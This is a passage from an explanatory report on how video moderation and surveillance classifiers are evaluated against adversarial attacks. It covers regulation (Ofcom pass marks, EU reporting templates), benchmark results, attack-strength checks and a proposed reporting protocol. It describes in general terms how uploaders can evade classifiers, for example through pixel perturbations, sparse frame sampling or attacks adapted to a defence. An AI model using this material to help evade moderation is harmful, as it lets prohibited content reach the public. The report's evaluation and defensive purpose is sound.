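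Attacks make this shortcut less reliable. Ordinary misses tend to have scores just below the threshold, but an attack can push a prohibited video's score close to zero, into a group that reviewers rarely sample. The estimate can still be right on average, but it then depends on the few such videos that reviewers happen to sample. A platform could reduce the problem by using a second classifier with a different encoder to group the videos.

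A platform can also estimate its error rate from appeals, which is cheaper but can be badly misleading. Suppose it removes all 5,945 flagged videos automatically, and a tenth of the uploaders of harmless videos appeal and win. The platform restores about 500 videos and can report an error rate of 8.4%, although 84% of its removals were wrong. If 200 violators used the attack, the reported rate would be 8.6%. It would not include the 114 additional misses, because nobody appeals when a prohibited video stays up.

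Since November 2024, an EU regulation (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024)) has set common templates for the reports. The templates make platforms' figures easier to compare, but each figure still depends on how the platform looks for its errors. The published error rates combine attacked and unattacked uploads from ordinary operation, so a rate can be low even if an attack almost always works, as long as few people use it.

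### Ofcom's pass marks

The UK comes closest to a numerical threshold. Ofcom, its online safety regulator, can order a platform or search engine to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). To be accredited, the technology must meet the standards the government published in September in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

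The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets pass marks for the technology. It defines an adversarial attack as manipulating input data to deceive the technology, and gives input perturbations as an example. One of its objectives is that the technology "can effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial attacks" while maintaining its accuracy.

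| What the assessor scores | Minimum score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Testing of performance, including the false positive rate | 80 |
| Every other objective, including the response to attacks | 40 |
| Each of four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness, maintainability | 60 |
| Overall | 60 |

The assessor scores the evidence that a developer submits, giving five points per question for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and otherwise none. The score for an objective is the percentage of available points earned. If Ofcom asked five questions about attacks, a developer with robust and comprehensive evidence on two and no evidence on the other three would get 10 of 25 points, for a score of 40, and pass that objective.

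A score of 40 therefore does not mean that the technology stops 40% of attacks. The draft sets no maximum ASR or false positive rate, although it requires developers to measure the false positive rate. Its pass marks rule out weak evidence on every question, since one point per question gives a score of only 20. The overall pass mark adds no further requirement, because a weighted average of four scores of at least 60 cannot be below 60.

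Only technology that Ofcom might order a service to use needs accreditation. A platform's own classifier for graphic violence doesn't need it, nor does a surveillance system. An order can cover terrorism content only where users share it publicly, but it can also cover child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content in private messages.

Ofcom's Codes of Practice apply more widely. A service that follows them counts as complying with the relevant safety duties, but it may take other measures instead if it records and explains them. Ofcom cannot use the Codes to recommend scanning private content, according to its account of the legal framework.

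In 2025, Ofcom proposed criteria for proactive technology, which searches for harmful material without waiting for a report. One criterion was an "appropriate balance between precision and recall". Providers would have to consider how common the material is on their service and what share of flagged content is harmless, both of which relate to the 16% precision in the example. Moderators would also have to review an "appropriate proportion" of what the technology detects.

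In the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith objects that these are factors to consider, with no limits. Two similar platforms could accept very different numbers of wrongful removals, and Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith argues that users could not predict whether a platform would block their posts, and that a court could not judge whether the interference was proportionate. But a single limit would also be hard to justify, because a false positive rate of 0.5% gives a precision of 16% when one upload in a thousand breaks the rules and 66% when one in a hundred does.

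Ofcom's *Statement* of 16 November 2026 recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified "image-based" child sexual abuse material. Hash matching cannot do this, so the recommendation increases reliance on classifiers. The recommendation covers all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms, according to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*. Ofcom expects its new measures to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them, as CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports. Next spring, Ofcom plans to consult on proactive technology for a broader range of harms.

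Ofcom is also considering whether to direct certain services to use specific technologies, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Such directions could replace weak classifiers with better ones, and Ofcom could test each technology once for everyone. But if many platforms ran the same classifier, a perturbation that fooled it on one would probably fool it on the others.

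### Should robustness tests be mandatory?

The argument for mandatory tests is that other figures don't show how well a classifier resists attack. Overall accuracy hardly changes under attack, appeal figures leave out misses, and a buyer of camera software cannot see how it would respond to an attack the seller never tried. Developers can also overrate their own defences, as the later retest of temporal shuffling showed.

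The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026) asked Ofcom in February to stop leaving implementation and self-assessment "to industry alone". It called for periodic independent audits of both the measures in use and the criteria for judging them. Ofcom's draft standards partly meet this request, because an outside assessor grades the evidence, but the developer still supplies it.

The most practical objection to independent performance testing is its cost. When Ofcom consulted on the standards, one of its proposed approaches relied on such testing. The tester would need both illegal and harmless material, and would have to keep it up to date and reduce the risk that developers had already used it. The law also tightly restricts who may hold child sexual abuse material. The draft standards rely on an audit instead.

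The number of videos needed is a smaller obstacle. About 370 prohibited videos that the classifier catches without an attack are enough to estimate an attack success rate of 60% to within five percentage points. Computation can cost more, particularly for slow defences such as VideoPure. The expense would be harder for a small file-sharing service to bear than for a large platform, which is a reason to test a shared product once and not at every service that uses it.

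Another objection to testing is that a detailed report could help attackers by revealing which frames a system samples or which perturbations defeat it. They could exploit this until the developer fixed the problem. A tester can reduce the risk by sharing the details only with the developer and the regulator, and publishing just the type of attack, the budget and the success rate. Keeping everything secret would protect less than it seems to, because outsiders can already prepare attacks on a public encoder.

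Developers can also tune a classifier to pass a published test without making it robust to other attacks. If a rule had required testing with PGD, the mixture-of-experts model would have received credit for partly withstanding it, even though the model failed completely under the joint attack. Testers would need to be free to adapt their attacks to each system, but this would make scores harder to compare between systems.

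Critics can also point out that few people need an adversarial perturbation to evade a classifier. An uploader can hide prohibited material in a long video that the system samples sparsely, or send it by private message. Someone avoiding a camera can cover their face or stay out of view. If most evasion takes these forms, testing only pixel changes of 8/255 would put money into the less likely threat and could give a false sense of security.

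This is a good argument against a narrow test but a weaker one against testing in general. Ofcom's draft objective already covers "circumventions of intended use" as well as adversarial attacks, so an assessor could begin with sparse sampling, borders and repeated frames, which are easy to try, and leave computed perturbations for systems that pass. The case for mandatory tests is strongest where a regulator can order a platform to use a particular technology, because the platform cannot choose a more robust one. The case is weaker for a small service whose moderators watch every flagged video, although they never see the videos that an attack keeps from being flagged.

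## How robustness is measured

A robustness score depends heavily on how the tester calculates it. VCR-Bench, the open-source benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, evaluates 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences with a common procedure. The models' average robust accuracy is 67.0% under one attack and 5.2% under another.

The main experiments use 100 random videos from Kinetics-400. White-box attacks have a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 20 rounds of search, and iterative black-box attacks have up to 200 rounds.

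### From success rate to robust accuracy

The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over the attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| TimeSformer | 75.18% | 66.06% | 25.52% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

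The last column follows from the other two:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

Robust accuracy is 0.8673 × 0.3111 = 0.2698 for UniFormerV2 and 0.7996 × 0.5050 = 0.4038 for TAdaFormer. The formula assumes that videos the model got wrong before the attack stay wrong, and that any wrong label counts as a successful attack. If only the attacker's chosen label counted, a video that ended up with some other wrong label would lower robust accuracy without raising the ASR.

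TSM and VideoMAEv2 have almost the same robust accuracy, but TSM has a much lower attack success rate (ASR). VideoMAEv2 is the better choice for an operator because it is about as accurate under attack and 21 percentage points more accurate without one. TSM's lower ASR is more interesting to a researcher studying which designs resist perturbations. A paper that reports clean accuracy along with either robust accuracy or ASR gives both readers what they need.

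The most accurate model here, UniFormerV2, loses more than two-thirds of its correct answers. Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not explain robustness, and suggest that how a model combines evidence across frames matters more than its size or whether it is a transformer.

### Averages over attacks

The model results make every classifier look more robust than it is, because they average strong attacks with weak ones. The defence results are more informative because they list seven attacks separately. Without a defence, mean robust accuracy across the models is between 3.8% and 9.2% under five of these attacks, and 65.0% and 67.0% under the other two.

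The average over all seven attacks is 23.7%. Without the two weak attacks, the average for the same models is 6.8%. A benchmark that reports averages will therefore make models look more robust whenever someone adds an attack that barely works, even though a real attacker wouldn't use it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends taking the worst case for each video, so a video counts as fooled if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose a model classifies ten videos correctly, attack A fools it on videos 1 to 6, and attack B fools it on videos 5 to 9. The attacks' success rates are 60% and 50%, which average 55%. But only video 10 survives both attacks, so the per-video attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. Adding another attack can raise this rate but cannot lower it.

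The per-video figure applies to an attacker who can try every attack on a copy of the model and keep whichever works. An attacker relying on transfer has to choose an attack without knowing whether it will work, so their success rate would be closer to that of a single attack, unless they can upload the video repeatedly.

### Reading the defence results

The next table shows robust accuracy with no defence and with six simple treatments of the video. The last two columns cover all seven attacks. StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The Korhonen and LPIPS attacks originally targeted models that rate picture quality.

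| Treatment | I-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | LPIPS | Mean of seven | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 3.8% | 23.7% | 3.8% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 6.8% | 35.1% | 6.8% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 8.0% | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 4.4% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| Temporal shuffling | 5.3% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 3.6% | 26.8% | 3.6% |
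| Flipping | 5.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 4.1% | 23.9% | 4.1% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% | 21.1% | 2.9% |

Rotation raises mean robust accuracy by 12.5 points, but more than half of that gain comes from the Korhonen attack alone. An attacker who knew about the rotation would choose the LPIPS attack and reduce the models' accuracy to 8.0%. No treatment keeps robust accuracy above 10% in the worst case.

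Under StAdv, rotation lowers robust accuracy from 67.0% to 63.5%, even though it also lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 9.6% to 7.7%. Dividing robust accuracy by 1 − ASR gives a clean accuracy of about 74% without treatment and 69% with rotation, so rotation causes more errors than it prevents.

The same calculation gives a clean accuracy of only about 54% for the LPIPS attack, so Plinskiy and colleagues probably ran it on a different set of models. Its robust accuracy of 3.8%, the lowest in the first row, is therefore not evidence that it is stronger than I-FGSM, which has the same ASR of 93.0%.

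Plinskiy and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence whose gradient they could compute or approximate. Their published table does not show which defences this excluded, so some of the larger robustness gains may come from attacks that ignored the defence.

### What 100 videos can show

If a model classifies 40 of 100 attacked videos correctly, the standard error of its robust accuracy is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 50%. Averaging over several attacks, as in TAdaFormer's 40.38%, can narrow the interval only a little, because the number of videos stays the same.

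Eleven of the 19 models in the published results have robust accuracies between 24% and 29%, which are too close to rank with only 100 test videos. TAdaFormer's lead is more convincing, partly because all the models were tested on the same videos. Suppose one model gets 40 videos right and another gets 28. If their results differ on 30 videos, the first model must be right on 21 of them and the second on 9, and equally robust models would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. If their results differ on 50, the split is 31 to 19, which would happen about 12% of the time. A benchmark should publish results for each video so that readers can make this comparison.

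The ASR is less precise for weak models because it covers only the videos they classify correctly. R(2+1)D classifies about 47 of the 100 correctly, so its ASR of 76.92% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Some runs apparently used fewer videos or a different selection, since one reported accuracy is 86.73% and accuracy on exactly 100 videos would be a whole percentage.

A larger sample would be practical. Testing about 1,000 videos would reduce the margin of error to three percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes tests on 1,024 examples for each model. TAdaFormer took an average of 31 seconds per video on a data-centre graphics card, so 1,024 videos would take about nine hours per attack.

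### Choices that move a score

VCR-Bench samples the same frames every time, which makes results reproducible but also removes the uncertainty an uploader would face against a system that samples at random.

Measured robustness also depends on how many clips are used to classify each video. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses one clip per video, while *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) uses ten per Kinetics video. Suppose a system averages ten clips that each give the correct label a score of 0.80. An attack that alters only one clip cannot reduce the average below 0.72. The model would look robust only because the attack left the other nine clips unchanged.

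A budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm means the same thing for one frame as for a whole clip, since it limits each pixel value separately. The meaning of an L2 budget depends on whether it applies to each frame or to the whole clip. A limit of 3 on each of 16 frames allows a total of √16 × 3 = 12, four times as much as a limit of 3 on the clip. Papers that use the L2 norm therefore need to specify whether the limit is per frame or per clip.

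A model can look robust because the attack ran too few rounds of search. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of rounds and checking that the success rate does not rise. In VCR-Bench, attacks on TAdaFormer used an average of 18.86 of the 20 rounds, compared with 11.37 for VideoMAE. If every failed attack used all 20 rounds and every successful one stopped as soon as it succeeded, the successful attacks on TAdaFormer took nearly 18 rounds on average. In that case, many more might have succeeded with 40 rounds. This estimate is rough because some attacks evidently continue after they succeed. Attacks on another model, ActionCLIP, used all 20 rounds on average despite a success rate of 72%.

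Plinskiy and colleagues instead attribute TAdaFormer's result to its way of adapting to changes over time, which they say makes it harder to steer towards a chosen label. Running the longer attack would help decide between the two explanations.

The attacker's goal also affects the score. The model results come from targeted attacks, which are harder because they must produce a particular wrong label. When the only labels are "allowed" and "prohibited", any error is enough, so a targeted result on 400 action classes may understate the risk to a moderation model.

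The definition of success can change a comparison. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) reports both a "deception rate" and an attack success rate at a perturbation budget of 4/255. With ten queries, the new attack led earlier transfer attacks by 12.4% in deception rate and 7.5% in attack success rate. Pony and colleagues excluded videos that the model had misclassified as well as "over-fitted" ones, so their fooling rates cover a narrower group of videos than an ordinary attack success rate.

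### Making sure the attack is strong enough

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find errors that the tester missed. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this bound is often loose. They applied one fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, to more than 50 defended image classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%.

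Auto-PGD, one part of AutoAttack, corrects PGD's dependence on a well-chosen step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving. The tester has to choose only the number of rounds.

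Another part deals with overconfident models. Suppose a model gives three labels raw scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first is correct. Its probability is about 98%, and cross-entropy still has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but now the probability of an error is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which a computer will normally round to zero. The gradient vanishes, and the attack has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that depends on the ratio

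−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. The result is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

This loss needs at least three labels, and its targeted version needs four, so neither works on a moderation model with only two. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. If Square Attack succeeds more often than the gradient attacks, the defence is probably hiding the gradient.

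AutoAttack does not find every weakness either. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to choose a combination of attacks and ran it on 45 leading image defences. For 29 of them, the combined attacks reduced robust accuracy below the lowest figure then known.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence called Sabre, whose original evaluation reported higher accuracy under 100 rounds of PGD than under a single step of FGSM. This suggests a fault in the test or the defence. Carlini and colleagues list similar checks. A larger perturbation budget should always raise the attack's success rate, a very large one should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, and random noise of the same size should do less harm than a computed perturbation. They also warn against following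 their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item.

### Measuring what a viewer would notice

A successful attack matters less to an uploader if it ruins the video, so Plinskiy and colleagues also report how much each attack changes the picture. The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. PSNR expresses it in decibels:

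PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE).

Besides the structural similarity index (SSIM), the benchmark reports LPIPS, which measures how much two pictures differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower value means a closer match. VMAF, which Netflix developed, combines several measures to predict how viewers would rate the video on a scale from 0 to 100.

These measures do not always rank attacks the same way. Attacks on ILA produced the lowest SSIM of the 19 models, 0.912, but a fairly good VMAF of 95.4. Attacks on TimeSformer produced a higher SSIM, 0.941, but the lowest VMAF, 90.9.

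Averaging PSNR can also hide visible damage. Attacks on TAdaFormer had a mean MSE of 15.68, which corresponds to a PSNR of 36.2 dB, yet the average PSNR was 41.94 dB. The two figures differ because PSNR is a logarithmic function of MSE. If one attack has an MSE of 1 and another has an MSE of 30, their PSNRs are 48.1 and 33.4 dB. The average is 40.7 dB, although one of the two videos looks considerably worse than that.

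Most of these measures score frames one at a time, so they can miss flicker. For example, one attack might add 8 to the brightness of a plain grey area in every frame, raising it from 120 to 128, while another alternates between adding and subtracting 8. Only the second attack causes flicker, but every frame has a PSNR of 30.1 dB and an SSIM of about 0.998 under both. The standard version of VMAF includes a motion term but computes it from the original video, so added flicker doesn't affect that term.

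A simple remedy is to report the average squared change in the perturbation from one frame to the next, as in the roughness penalty used by Pony and colleagues. This is 0 for the steady change and 16² = 256 for the alternating one. Choosing an acceptable value still requires testing with viewers, who need to see moving video because people in Hwang's study who spotted altered frames as stills missed them when the video played.

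### Benchmarks for natural corruption

Other benchmarks measure how accurate classifiers are under noise, blur, bad weather and compression, without an attacker. Yi and colleagues applied 12 such corruptions at five levels of severity to videos from Kinetics and Something-Something V2. They averaged accuracy over all 60 combinations and divided it by accuracy on the uncorrupted videos to get a relative score. The next table gives some of their results on Kinetics.

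| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | H.265 compression (CRF) | Packet loss | Mean of 12 | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 69.2% | 33.4% | 40.7% | 59.1% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 78.5% |
| I3D | 70.5% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 60.8% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| TimeSformer | 82.2% | 74.7% | 55.3% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 86.9% |

Fog harmed all three models more than compression did. Training on noisy videos was a poor general remedy. For a small 3D ResNet, it raised accuracy under shot noise from 47.7% to 61.9%, but it lowered accuracy in fog from 40.5% to 28.7% and reduced mean accuracy over all corruptions.

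Schiappa and colleagues tested six models with 90 perturbations and also found that transformers were usually more robust than convolutional networks. Shuffling or freezing frames hurt performance only slightly on Kinetics but much more on Something-Something V2, where reversing an action can turn it into a different one. Yi and colleagues found that larger models and those needing more computation were more robust, but Schiappa and colleagues found that a small network could match much larger ones.

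Many corruption tests alter each video frame separately, a practice that *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises for ignoring the connections between frames. In *MVTamperBench* (2024), Agarwal, Panda and colleagues test video-language models on five kinds of tampering, including dropping, repeating and replacing parts of a video, and cite interference with surveillance footage as a reason. Performance varied widely between models, with InternVL2-8B doing well and Llama-VILA1.5-8B severely affected.

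Simulated weather can also rank models in the wrong order. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open video-language models on questions about corrupted videos and found that 12 artificial corruptions lowered their accuracy by between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than Cosmos-Reason2 in artificial rain, snow, fog and darkness, but Cosmos-Reason2 did better in all four conditions on footage from real drives. Even so, training another model on artificially corrupted video raised its accuracy on the real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%.

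Of these benchmarks, *RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to moderation and surveillance. It adds corruptions to the test videos of XD-Violence, a dataset of violent and normal scenes with sound, and measures average precision, which is a detector's precision averaged over different levels of recall. An existing detector scored 78.36% on clean videos, 58.70% in fog and 52.47% after a change in contrast. AlMarri and colleagues' method, which gives the picture less weight when its features look unusual, scored 69.21% after the change in contrast.

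### Why a corruption test is not an attack test

Corruption benchmarks measure the average case. If [·] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they estimate

average over videos x and corruptions c of [F(c(x)) = y].

An attack test looks for the worst case within the budget:

average over videos x of min [F(x + δ) = y] over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Random trials rarely find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who can search for it may need only a few rounds.

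TimeSformer, which appears in both kinds of benchmark, keeps 86.9% of its accuracy under Yi and colleagues' corruptions but 34% under the attacks in VCR-Bench. The two tests used different versions of Kinetics, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. In VCR-Bench's defence results, which allow a more direct comparison, blurring clean videos reduces the models' average accuracy from about 74% to 68%, while I-FGSM reduces it to 5%.

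A good corruption score may even depend on a warning sign that an attacker can avoid triggering. AlMarri and colleagues' method works because fog and poor contrast make the picture's features look unusual. An attacker could search for a perturbation that changes the anomaly score while keeping the features close to normal, and the method would still rely on the picture.

Attack tests cannot replace corruption tests either. Heavy fog changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255, so robustness to attacks within that budget is weak evidence of robustness on a foggy night. *CAM-VFD* (2026), which presents a detector of forged video, sensibly evaluates compression, noise and blur as "passive signal degradation" and adversarial attacks as a separate threat.

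### A reporting protocol

For a moderation model, the main result should be recall under attack at a fixed false positive rate. The tester sets the threshold on unattacked harmless videos and then keeps it fixed. Otherwise a developer could lower the threshold until the model caught most attacked videos, even if it then flagged many harmless ones too. A separate test should measure how often an attack gets harmless videos flagged.

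The test has to start with a video file and run it through the system's own decoding, frame sampling, resizing and aggregation. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that vision-language models are highly sensitive to resampling even in still images, so a different resizing method could change the score before any attack. If the platform compresses uploads, the tester should too, and the attack should account for the compression. If the system samples frames at random, each video needs several runs, and a video flagged in seven of ten runs would count as 0.7 of a detection.

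Test videos should come from the setting where the model will be used. Sports clips from YouTube are a poor substitute for footage of a dim car park or for the material a platform prohibits. The tester should run several attacks, adapt them to any defence, and count a prohibited video as caught only if the system flags it under every attack. Repeating the test at several attack budgets shows whether robustness declines gradually or collapses just above the official limit.

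A report on an imaginary classifier might contain these results.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, no attack | 100 of 20,000 (0.5%) | 0.41% to 0.61% |
| Recall, no attack | 380 of 400 (95.0%) | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| Recall under the strongest single attack | 152 of 400 (38.0%) | 33.4% to 42.8% |
| Recall, worst case per video | 114 of 400 (28.5%) | 24.3% to 33.1% |

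The per-video ASR is (380 − 114)/380, or 70%. Measuring the false positive rate requires by far the largest sample because the rate is so low. With 1,000 harmless videos, a rate of 0.5% would mean only five errors, and the true rate could be more than twice as high.

A surveillance report should count incidents and false alarms per camera per day instead of individual frames. Neighbouring decisions tend to be similar, so the tester can calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole cameras at random from the test set and recalculating the result each time. With only five cameras, the interval will be wide however many hours they recorded.
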